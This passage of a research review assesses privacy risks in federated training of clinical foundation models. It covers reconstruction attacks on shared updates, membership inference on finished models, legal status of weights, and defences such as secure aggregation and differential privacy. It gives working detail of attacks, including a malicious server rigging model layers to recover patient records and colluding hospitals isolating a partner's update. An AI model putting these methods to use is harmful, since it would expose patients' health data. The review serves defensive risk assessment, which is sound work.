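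Generative attacks start from a model that can produce realistic images of the right kind. The attacker searches over the model's inputs, which are far fewer than the pixels in an image. The resulting images look convincing but may not show the patient. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradients with random noise in one such attack and still got images similar in subject to the originals, as long as the attacker knew the labels. With chest X-rays, such an attack could produce a realistic picture of pneumonia that contains nothing about the actual patient. Other generative methods aim to recover the original pixels.

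Generative attacks usually need images similar to the victim's, as *GUIDE* (2025) points out. Guo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a server may not know what data the participants hold. The requirement is easier to meet in medicine. For example, the server in a brain scan federation knows the data are brain scans, and researchers can download large collections of them.

Analytic attacks use the division shown above and can recover records exactly. For large batches, they usually need a malicious server to set up the model so that some neurons each respond to only one patient. According to *Aegis* (2026), the known attacks that work at scale are limited by the batch size relative to the size of the first fully connected layer. In a test by Guo and colleagues, an attack that added a layer with 1,000 neurons recovered 60 to 64 of 64 images at batch sizes of up to 64. Hospitals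 can detect this tampering only if they inspect the model before training it.

### Reconstructions of medical images

Medical images have features that help an attacker. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) tested a defence against attacks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. It drew on work by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who strengthened attacks on medical images by giving the attacker a template image and statistics from the network's batch normalisation layers.

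Batch-normalization layers keep running averages of the network's internal signals, and hospitals often send these averages along with the parameters. At each step, the new average is normally 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's average. If the server sends out an average of 0.50 and receives 0.53 after one step, the batch's average must have been 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. These values describe the contrast and brightness of the hospital's images. Jiang, Ma and Yang note that they are especially informative in medicine, where images in one dataset vary less than everyday photographs.

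The template helps an attacker because all chest X-rays share a layout, so the attack can start from something close to the patient's image. The shared layout also makes successful attacks harder to interpret, because a reconstruction can resemble the original just by looking like an average chest. A useful test would compare the reconstruction with both the patient's image and the most similar image from a public collection. If the public image were just as close, the attack would have revealed little about the patient.

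Jiang, Ma and Yang also point out that when training starts from a pretrained model, the early updates are more sensitive to individual images. Hospitals that continue pretraining an existing model might therefore expose more at first. However, taking several local steps weakens the attack, and the study's tests included the extreme case of a hospital with a single image.

### Do these attacks work in realistic training?

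Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In their tests, it worked only early in training. They also show mathematically that more local steps make reconstruction much harder.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the attacker had several advantages but still mostly failed to reconstruct images. The attacker was a curious server that knew the correct labels and, in most tests, saw the update from one training step on one image. Of five modern image networks trained on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way.

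Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical imaging networks, which are often small and use low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Their study has clear limits for hospitals because it used only one target image per setting and excluded attacks that use a trained generator. Five of the seven researchers also list an affiliation with Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

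Guo and colleagues tested federated averaging more directly, using small images and one to five passes through the local data. They conclude that averaging after several steps resists optimisation attacks by itself, but the result depended heavily on the information available to the server. When the server had the hospital's training settings and could imitate the local training, the reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.30 to 0.53, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 when it treated the whole update as a single step. Extra passes did not clearly make reconstruction harder. With batches of 16 and a server that had the settings, similarity was 0.51 after one pass and 0.53 after five.

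The sites in a hospital federation usually train with the same settings, which the server's operator will know. Du and colleagues rank knowledge of these settings among the stronger assumptions an attack can rely on, along with knowledge of the data's distribution and access to batch normalisation statistics. That ranking suits a service with millions of phones better than a consortium of hospitals that has agreed on one pipeline. Newer attacks may depend less on the settings. *NL-SME* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing images from updates that combine several training steps, without repeating the participant's local training.

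The dispute over gradient inversion continues. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) treats it as a basic weakness of federated learning, citing attacks on large batches and attacks that accumulate information over several rounds. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A curious server is unlikely to recover clear images from a large modern network after many local steps, but small networks, small batches and shared normalisation statistics carry a real risk.

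Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which a regulator had to judge that risk. Two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that the local model's weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the pilot was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, but Valadi and colleagues tested only images.

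### Exact recovery of tabular records

Tabular data was long thought to be harder to attack than images, partly because an attacker can't tell whether a reconstructed record is right. Errors in a reconstructed photograph are visible, but a record that mixes two patients can look like a real third patient. In the example above, −2 would look wrong if the value were a blood pressure, but an age of 61 and a potassium level of 4.3 would not.

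Diana and colleagues removed this obstacle with an attack by a malicious server. The server sets up the first layer so that each neuron responds only to records beyond a certain cut-off. Comparing neurons with neighbouring cut-offs reveals the combined contribution of the records between them. The server then uses a mathematical test to check whether it has separated those records, and if not, looks more closely in the next round.

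One attack was tested on American census records, using a network with three fully connected layers. When the participant trained on all 2,048 records in one step, the server recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds and confirmed in round 12 that they were all correct. After four rounds, an earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, but could not tell them apart.

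They then let the participant take several steps before sending an update. The table shows results for 1,024 records in batches of 128, after 30 rounds of attack. The batch size determines the number of steps.

| Passes through the data | Local steps per round | Records recovered correctly | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 560 (55%) | 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 419 (41%) | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 324 (32%) | 29 |
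| 5 | 40 | 259 (25%) | 27 |

More steps reduced the damage but did not stop it, and the test for correctness was no longer perfect. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the participant's model changed little during each round. A higher learning rate would probably have disrupted the attack more.

The attack also needs a malicious server and a network that feeds patient values straight into a fully connected layer. It gives every neuron in that layer the same weights, which a hospital could spot with a simple check. Small prediction models trained on tables from a few hundred patients, like the one for children's clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, are closer to this setup than large pretrained models are.

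### Hundreds of steps before each exchange

Federated pretraining takes far more local steps than most of these tests. Each site in the brain MRI study by Yu and colleagues took 200 steps before every exchange. In the ten-round intensive care experiment, the hospitals took roughly 280 to 660 steps per round. The longest test by Diana and colleagues used 40 steps, and most of the tests by Valadi and colleagues used one.

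Complete reconstruction of brain scans is implausible because the update contains too few numbers. With one cube of 4.1 million voxels per step, 200 steps cover about 819 million voxel values, while the update contains 102 million numbers. An attacker would have to fill in the rest from knowledge of what brains look like. Some scans could still leak even if most did not.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from joining a federation, but they may also take the greatest privacy risk. One of BrainFedFM's 42 sites has only 70 scans, so over 150 rounds the model trains on each scan more than 400 times on average. The server receives 150 updates based on the same few people, and an attack that combines rounds could use them all. Larger sites spread the same number of training steps over far more patients. BrainFedFM also sends block-by-block summaries with each update, which would give an attacker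 a little more information.

Two features of pretraining could make leakage worse than in the published tests. Pretraining from scratch begins with random parameters, and Du and colleagues found attacks most effective early in training. The error in masked pretraining also depends on the image itself, rather than on one label per image as in a classifier, so the error signal could contain more detail about the patient.

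Reconstruction should also be harder because neither model is likely to send the batch normalisation statistics that strengthen attacks on medical images. Transformers like the intensive care model don't normally keep these running averages, and neither do networks of the type that BrainFedFM is based on. Exchanging updates less often also reduces the exposure. In the intensive care study, five rounds worked nearly as well as ten, and would give the server half as many updates, each covering twice as many patients.

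These protections are weaker against a malicious server. According to Guo and colleagues, one attack that adds a layer to the model has a variant that still works under federated averaging. Diana and colleagues cite work showing that targeted changes to a transformer can let an attacker recover its input directly. That work concerned text, but the intensive care model is also a transformer, and its vocabulary is much smaller than a language model's.

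Neither Yu and colleagues nor Burkhart and colleagues report trying to reconstruct patient data from the shared updates. Both studies were simulations, so the researchers could test this without asking any hospital for access. They could save one site's updates after 1, 10, 50 and 200 steps and try to reconstruct patient data from each, assuming an attacker who knows all the training settings. The smallest site would be the best place to start.

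## What can the finished model reveal, and does the law treat it as patient data?

A pretrained model can retain traces of individual patients, and every hospital in the federation gets a copy. Two recent studies of health-record models found only weak traces and no reliable way to extract a particular patient's diagnosis. A study of heart-tracing models found much stronger signs of such traces, though some may come from the recording equipment. European law doesn't automatically treat a finished model as personal data or as anonymous, and hospitals that call it anonymous have to show why. US rules leave the question largely open.

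Encryption or secure aggregation can hide what each hospital sends during training, but neither changes the combined model or anything it has retained about patients. Anyone with a copy of the model can query it as often as they like and try attacks that did not exist when the hospitals trained it.

### Memorisation, membership and attributes

A model has memorised something about a patient if it can reproduce a fact that it could not have worked out from general medical patterns. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should suggest tuberculosis if the record mentions weight loss and a cough. But if the record mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model still suggests tuberculosis because that patient was in its training data,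 it has memorised the diagnosis.

Attackers can exploit memorisation in two main ways. In membership inference, they work out whether the training data included a given person. In attribute inference, they use the model and some known facts about a person to infer an unknown one, such as a psychiatric diagnosis.

Membership in the training data can be sensitive by itself. If a model learned only from patients at an HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership in a broad federation reveals less. An attacker who learns that someone's scan helped to train BrainFedFM can't tell whether that person is a healthy UK Biobank volunteer or a patient with a brain tumour, unless the attacker can also tell which of the 42 sites supplied the scan.

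### How a membership test works

Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The simplest test of whether a known patient's record was used in training therefore compares the model's error on that record with its errors on records from similar people whose data was not used.

Suppose a model trained on patient records has an average loss per event of 1.10 for one patient, and only 10 of 1,000 similar patients outside the training data have a lower loss. An attacker who guesses that everyone below 1.10 was in the training data will wrongly flag 1% of outsiders. If 5% of the patients in the training data also fall below 1.10, the attacker will correctly identify that 5%.

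The value of that result to an attacker depends on how likely the person already seemed to be in the training data. If that probability was 50%, a score below 1.10 raises it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 83%. If only one person in 100 from the area was in the data, the score raises the probability from 1% to about 5%.

The comparison group matters because some records, such as a short stay with normal results, have a low penalty whether or not the model has seen them. Attackers can allow for this by training shadow models on data they control. They compare how these models respond to records inside and outside their training data, then apply what they learn to the target model. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), earlier research linked the success of such attacks to overfitting, but a 2022 study found that the standard version substantially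 underestimates what a model leaks.

### Tests on health-record models

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, the public research database from Beth Israel Deaconess. They gave it varying amounts of a patient's record, removed any codes for the sensitive condition, and measured how well the model's continuations predicted three kinds of sensitive diagnosis. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

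| Information given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes of the record | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

An attacker who knew only someone's age would learn little. Higher scores with longer records don't prove memorisation, because a doctor would also guess better with more information. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little more than a history of falls.

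To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed the patient's age and treated a sharp change in the prediction as a sign of memorisation. This test is ambiguous because the risk of many conditions varies with age. In their own example of substance abuse, the prediction falls for older patients.

A membership test used up to 1,024 tokens of each record from 10,000 patients, some in the training data and some not. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

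In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and tested it in three ways. They compared training patients with new patients throughout, which makes their results easier to interpret.

In the first test, the model was given up to 400 tokens from a patient's record and asked to reproduce the next 100. At its best stage of training, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in its training data than for other patients, or less than one extra correct token in 100.

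Second, they tried to extract diagnoses of depression. They gave the model the shortest opening of each record that matched no other training patient, with depression left out, and generated 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had the diagnosis and 16.8% for new patients who had it, so the model did no better on patients it had seen. The test could have missed some leakage, because the diagnosis may come too late in a long record for the generated text to reach it.

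In the third test, Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record, trained a second model on these records, and had it predict each patient's label. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so any success above guessing has to come from memorisation. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

| Model | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, after 30,000 steps | 0.512 | 0.503 |
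| Full data, after 550,000 steps | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Deliberately overfitted on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The full model retained some information about individuals, but too little to identify most patients' labels with any confidence. The overfitted model recalled almost every label, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. If a small hospital continued training the shared model for many passes over a few hundred of its own patients, the model would move closer to the overfitted case. That local version would need its own test before anyone shared it.

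### Tests on heart tracings, notes and scans

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested four types of model pretrained without labels on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026). They used five public collections, training each model on one at a time. The attacker could see either a single score, such as the reconstruction error, or the model's full internal description of a recording.

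With the full description, the attack separated members from non-members perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.000) for both contrastive models on two collections. On the collection with the most recordings, which came from patients with high blood pressure, the four models' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.520 to 0.690.

These results probably overstate how well the attack recognises people. The outsiders came from different collections, so the attack could succeed by recognising the recording device or the way a collection was prepared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that tracing a recording to a contributing institution is also a privacy risk. Some test groups also seem to have been tiny, since many of the detection rates are simple fractions such as one third or two thirds. A handful of outsiders is too few to measure the 1% false-alarm rate the researchers set for their attack. A stronger test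 would keep some people from each collection out of training and use them as the outsiders.

The masked models usually leaked less through their internal descriptions. But on one small collection, an attack using a masked model's reconstruction error reached a ROC-AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.750 for one using its internal description. This could matter for BrainFedFM. An attacker needs the decoder to compute reconstruction error, so releasing only the encoder would make that attack harder for outsiders. The hospitals would still have the decoder, which they need for training.

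Clinical notes pose a further risk because they can contain names and telephone numbers. A model of hospital events can output only tokens from its vocabulary, and Burkhart and colleagues' vocabulary includes no names. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which simple prompts failed to extract patients' identities from a language model trained on notes, though its researchers warned that better attacks might succeed.

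Testing somebody else's finished model is harder. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Llemr, a language model adapted to MIMIC-IV records. The researchers had to sort patients into members and outsiders after training, and they note that this method has known weaknesses. The groups may differ in ways unrelated to training. A federation can avoid this problem by setting aside a random group of patients at each hospital before training starts.

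### Which patients are most exposed?

Patients with unusual records face the greatest risk because a model has few similar patients to learn from, so it may fit the individual more closely, and because an attacker can more easily connect a leaked record to a person. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore tested patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two cases raised concern, but both involved codes that already implied the sensitive condition, such as dependence on sedatives. The researchers also recommend separate tests for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the database.

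Patients at small sites may be exposed as well. BrainFedFM's training repeated the scans from its smallest site hundreds of times and gave small sites extra weight in the average. These choices help the model learn from small groups, but they could also increase memorisation of the people in them.

An attacker usually needs some information to begin with. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (2026), a later paper by Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, judges each risk by what the attacker must already know and what the model adds. Someone who needs the first 50 codes of a patient's record to extract one more diagnosis already has much of that record. The risk is greater if a few facts from social media are enough. The paper also notes that large data breaches often give attackers an easier route to patient information than attacks on models.

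### Did the federated studies run these tests?

Burkhart and colleagues report no test of memorisation or membership inference. They released their training software but do not mention releasing the trained model. Yu and colleagues compared the accuracy of BrainFedFM and other models on 20 datasets, but those comparisons cannot show whether BrainFedFM reveals who supplied its pretraining scans.

Burkhart and colleagues could easily extend the intensive care study by comparing the model's penalties on training patients with its penalties on held-out patients. Beth Israel would be the best place to start because its split was random, whereas in Chicago a difference could also reflect changes in care over time. Running the same comparison on the federated and pooled models would also show whether averaging reduces memorisation.

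### When is a model personal data under European law?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider every means the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national privacy regulators, applied this rule to trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident.

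A hospital that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB lists measures taken during training, tests against known attacks (including membership inference) and documentation of the results. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. Regulators may expect more of a publicly released model than of one that only employees can use. If regulators cannot confirm the claim from the evidence, they can conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

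One argument that a finished model is anonymous is that its parameters describe statistical relationships and include no patient's record. Another is that the two tests of health-record models found no reliable way to obtain a particular patient's data, and the most informative prompts already required much of the record. Hamburg's data protection authority went further in 2024 and concluded that large language models do not store personal data, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP expects national regulators to take different approaches.

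The opposite case starts from the EDPB's standard, which protects every individual. Attacks that do little better than guessing on average are not enough to meet it if the model has memorised one patient with a rare disease. The random-label test shows that a large record model can retain information about individuals, though only weakly. Hospitals also cannot recall a public model if someone invents a better attack.

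On this evidence, there is a reasonable case that a large model trained on patient records is anonymous if it stays inside the federation and has documented tests. The case is much weaker for a public model that nobody has tested, or for one trained heavily on a small group.

*TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's privacy authority, says hospitals in a federation have to assess the local models they exchange as well as the finished model. It describes reconstructing data from the local models as difficult and likely to work for only a fraction of the data, but still recommends safeguards where reconstruction is possible. The paper is explanatory and is not an official policy position.

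If the model or an update counts as personal data, the hospitals need a legal basis for sharing it, and patients may have a right to erasure. Removing one patient's influence from a finished model can require retraining it.

### Are the weights protected health information in the United States?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and certain companies that work for them. An organisation has two ways to show that information is no longer identifiable. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a person.

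According to Tonekaboni and colleagues' 2026 paper, it is legally uncertain how these rules apply to leakage from models. The argument that weights fall outside HIPAA is that they are numbers with no names or record numbers attached, and it is stronger if the hospitals removed the identifiers before training. The opposing argument is that a model able to reproduce a patient's history is another way of disclosing it. Evidence that a model can do this could undermine a Safe Harbor claim, because the hospital would then know that the information might identify someone.

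A hospital that relies on Safe Harbor may therefore prefer not to test its model, because a bad result would give it knowledge that patients could be identified, which Safe Harbor does not allow. Under Expert Determination, hospitals have a reason to test, since the expert needs evidence that the risk is very small. This makes Expert Determination the better choice for a federation that plans to release its model.

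HIPAA is more likely to cover updates than the finished model, because each update comes from one hospital and some attacks can reconstruct records from updates in small or badly configured federations. If an update does contain protected information, a company that runs the server for the hospitals would normally have to sign a contract accepting HIPAA's duties.

### What "the data never leave" gets wrong

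Keeping patient records inside each hospital helps a federation comply with privacy law but does not guarantee compliance. It avoids a central store that could expose everyone's records in one breach, and it fits the GDPR's principle of sharing no more data than necessary.

But the GDPR also applies to training on patient records inside the hospital, even if nothing leaves the building, because this is a use of personal data. Each hospital therefore still needs a legal basis and must inform patients. Using health data also requires a special exception, which the EDPB's opinion does not analyse.

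Under both legal systems, whether information counts as patient data depends on whether someone could identify a patient from it, so the argument is also wrong to rely on where the information is held. Sweden's privacy authority applied this test to the local model's weights in the heart-failure pilot. A contract like the German lung network's, under which a trained model does not count as patient data, can settle what the partners owe each other, but it does not bind a regulator.

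## What do the privacy protections prevent, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server without making the model less accurate, but it does not protect the finished model. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from the updates or the finished model, but it lowers accuracy. In published tests, it lowered accuracy by a few points when the training set had over a million images, and it made a tumour-outlining model trained on 131 scans useless. Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware give much the same protection as secure aggregation. Defences aimed only at gradient inversion reduce accuracy little but do not guarantee privacy.

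### Adding up numbers that the server cannot see

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 3, A and C on 1, and B and C on 5.

| Hospital | True value | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 − 1 | 7 |
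| B | 7 | −3 + 5 | 9 |
| C | 9 | +1 − 5 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server receives 7, 9 and 5. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the server learns only the correct total, 21. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and wrap around at the top, like a clock, so a masked value gives no hint of the true one.

Each pair of hospitals uses public keys to agree on a short secret seed, and both generate the same mask from it with the same random number generator, so they don't have to send each other a mask for every parameter (*SAFELearning*, 2021). For FedAvg's weighted average, each hospital multiplies its values by its number of patients before masking them, and the server divides the sum by the total number of patients. BrainFedFM would need more changes, because its server sets the weights from each site's own summaries.

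Secure aggregation does not protect a hospital if all its partners collude. The server sends the new average to everyone, so A and B can multiply it by three to get 21, then subtract their own values, 5 and 7, to get C's. Any method that gives the hospitals an exact average has this weakness. In a federation of three health systems, like the one Burkhart and colleagues simulated, any two could recover the third's update. With 42 hospitals, 41 would have to collude to isolate one.

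A malicious server could also send most hospitals a doctored model whose gradients are all zero, so that the total contains only the update of the one hospital it wants to study. Hospitals can guard against this by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the model each received.

### When a hospital drops out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the server gets a total of 7 + 9 = 16 instead of 12, the true total for A and B. The extra 4 comes from the masks they shared with C. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secrets into shares and gives one to each of the other hospitals. The server can then collect enough shares to rebuild the missing hospital's masks and remove them, as *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes.

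Rebuilding C's masks creates a new risk if C was only slow, because the server could then turn C's late masked value, 5, back into its true value, 9. Each hospital therefore adds a second, private mask. The other hospitals help the server remove either the pairwise masks of a hospital that dropped out or the private mask of one that stayed, but never both for the same hospital. Google's original protocol took five exchanges of messages per round, according to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022).

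If 42 hospitals each missed 1% of rounds, about a third of rounds would need this recovery step. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) shows that running time rises rapidly as more participants drop out. In a newer scheme, from *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), participants send recovery messages one at a time until the server has enough, instead of always sending enough for the worst case, but they must generate more random numbers. To withstand two colluding hospitals, each member of BrainFedFM's federation would need about 307 million random numbers, three for every parameter.

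Secure aggregation works only if enough hospitals stay in the round, and the federation sets that minimum. If one of three hospitals drops out, the total is the sum of only two values, so each remaining hospital can subtract its own value to find the other's. A federation of three should skip any round in which a hospital drops out.

### Faulty and poisoned updates

If hospital C mistakenly sends 900 instead of 9, the server receives a total of 912. That total shows that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. Smaller errors may go unnoticed.

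A hospital, or someone who has broken into its computers, can also poison the model on purpose, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden rule that leaves the model's normal behaviour unchanged. Such a rule could make the model classify any scan with a small white square in one corner as healthy. *SAFELearning* warns that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that the server often has no validation data to test them on. Krum and similar methods have to compare the hospitals' models, so they cannot run when the server sees only the total.

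The hospitals can test each new shared model on their own patients and reject it if it performs worse than the previous one. This catches large faults but not a well-made backdoor. The server can also add up the hospitals' updates in groups and compare the group totals. With 42 hospitals in six groups of seven, it could trace a fault to one group, but each hospital's update would then be combined with only six others instead of 41. A federation of three hospitals is too small to split this way.

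### Encryption and trusted hardware

With homomorphic encryption, the hospitals encrypt their updates, the server adds them without decrypting them, and the hospitals decrypt the total. If all the hospitals hold the same key, one that colludes with the server can decrypt everyone's update. Splitting the key removes this weakness because several hospitals must then cooperate to decrypt anything.

Encryption greatly increases the amount of data hospitals must send. The Paillier system, a standard method, turns each 4-byte parameter into a 512-byte encrypted value when used with a 2,048-bit key. BrainFedFM's upload would grow from 409 MB to 52 GB per round and take 70 minutes at 100 megabits per second instead of 33 seconds. Packing about 60 parameters into each encrypted value would reduce the upload to roughly 870 MB. Encryption also takes computing time, and Ren and Zhang describe the total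 overhead of cryptographic methods as substantial.

Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The hospitals check remotely which program is running there, then send it their updates. The program can inspect each update for faults before averaging, which is not possible with secure aggregation. Running only the averaging in the sealed area should add little overhead, since averaging is a light computation. But the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, for instance by watching how they use memory. Nobody seems to have published overhead figures for trusted hardware or secure aggregation in federated pretraining of clinical models.

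Neither method protects the finished model. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, call encryption "binary" because data are private while encrypted but exposed once decrypted, and someone has to decrypt them to use them.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy requires that training give almost the same results whether or not any one patient's data are included. In symbols,

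Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where M is the training procedure, including its random noise, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one patient's data, and O is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Researchers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records, according to Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*.

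Differential privacy limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker wrongly flags 1% of people who were not in the training data. Ignoring δ, the attacker can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those who were in it when ε = 1, 20% when ε = 3, and 99.97% when ε = 8, which is almost no limit. Real attacks usually identify far fewer people than these limits allow.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever anyone later does with the model. It weakens predictably each time a procedure uses the same data, which researchers call spending a privacy budget.

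At each training step, the usual method clips each patient's gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. The method then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each component of the sum, and divides by the batch size. No patient can change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

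Large models make this difficult. With σ and C both 1 and a batch of 100, the noise on each parameter is only 0.01. Over BrainFedFM's 102 million parameters, the noise has a total length of about 100, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1. A batch of 10,000 would reduce the noise to a length of about 1. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because noise partly cancels over many steps and does less harm when the useful gradients lie in a few directions. But Yu and colleagues trained on one scan cube per step and would need far larger batches.

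If each hospital adds noise before sending its update, the server and the other hospitals receive only protected updates. If the server adds the noise after averaging, the model needs less noise, but the server sees the raw updates. Secure aggregation can hide the raw updates from the server without requiring the extra noise. To reach a total noise standard deviation of 1, each of 42 hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.154, because the standard deviation of the summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of hospitals. If every hospital added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total would be 6.5. Colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise, so the others should each add a little more.

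### Protecting a patient or a whole hospital

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. Many imaging studies limit the influence of each image instead of each patient. If ε is 1 per image, a patient with five images has only about the protection of ε = 5. Developers of models trained on health records often pack several patients' stays into one training sequence, so gradient clipping would have to apply to each patient's events separately.

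Hospital-level protection hides whether a hospital took part. The server clips each hospital's whole update to length C and adds noise to the total. The noise on the averaged update is zC/N per parameter, where z sets the strength of the protection and N is the number of hospitals. When z and C are both 1, the noise is 0.333 for 3 hospitals and 0.024 for 42, so the same protection puts 14 times as much noise on each parameter in the smaller federation.

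In *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging*, Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that hospital-level noise sharply reduced accuracy even at ε values so high that they give almost no formal protection. They divided 25,000 brain CT images among 20 simulated hospitals, which trained a model to detect bleeding. The noise lowered the model's ROC-AUC from 0.909 to 0.704 at ε = 246. For outlining the prostate with six data sources, the Dice score fell from 0.877 to 0.414 at ε = 597 and to 0.136 at ε = 119.

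One remedy splits each hospital into several smaller participants, which raises the number of participants and lowers the noise. It brought the bleeding model back to 0.824 and the prostate model to 0.706 at the weakest protection. However, splitting a hospital into ten cuts the noise tenfold without reducing the hospital's combined influence on the average, so the guarantee seems to cover each tenth of the hospital's data rather than the whole hospital.

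Most clinical federations don't need hospital-level protection, since hospitals usually announce that they are taking part. Patients still need to stay hidden, and a hospital can protect them with the clipping and noise described above.

### Accuracy losses in medical imaging

Ziller and colleagues trained models from scratch on three datasets of very different sizes. The table gives the Dice score for outlining and the Matthews correlation coefficient for classification, which is 0 for random guesses and 100 for perfect ones.

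| Task | Images in the collection | No privacy | ε of a billion or more | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 1.3 million | 71.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Outlining the liver | 131 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 131 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

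Accuracy falls more with small collections because training uses each image in a larger share of the steps and usually makes more passes through the data. Ziller and colleagues explain that both increase the noise needed for the same ε.

Ziller and colleagues also tested a malicious server that controlled the model and set the batch size to one. It reconstructed nearly every image when training had no privacy protection and none when ε was a billion, so they concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. The noise defeated this attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but an ε of a billion guarantees nothing, and they warn that future attacks could do better. Ordinary training was also much safer. With the real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images in the largest collection, even without noise.

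### Private pretraining

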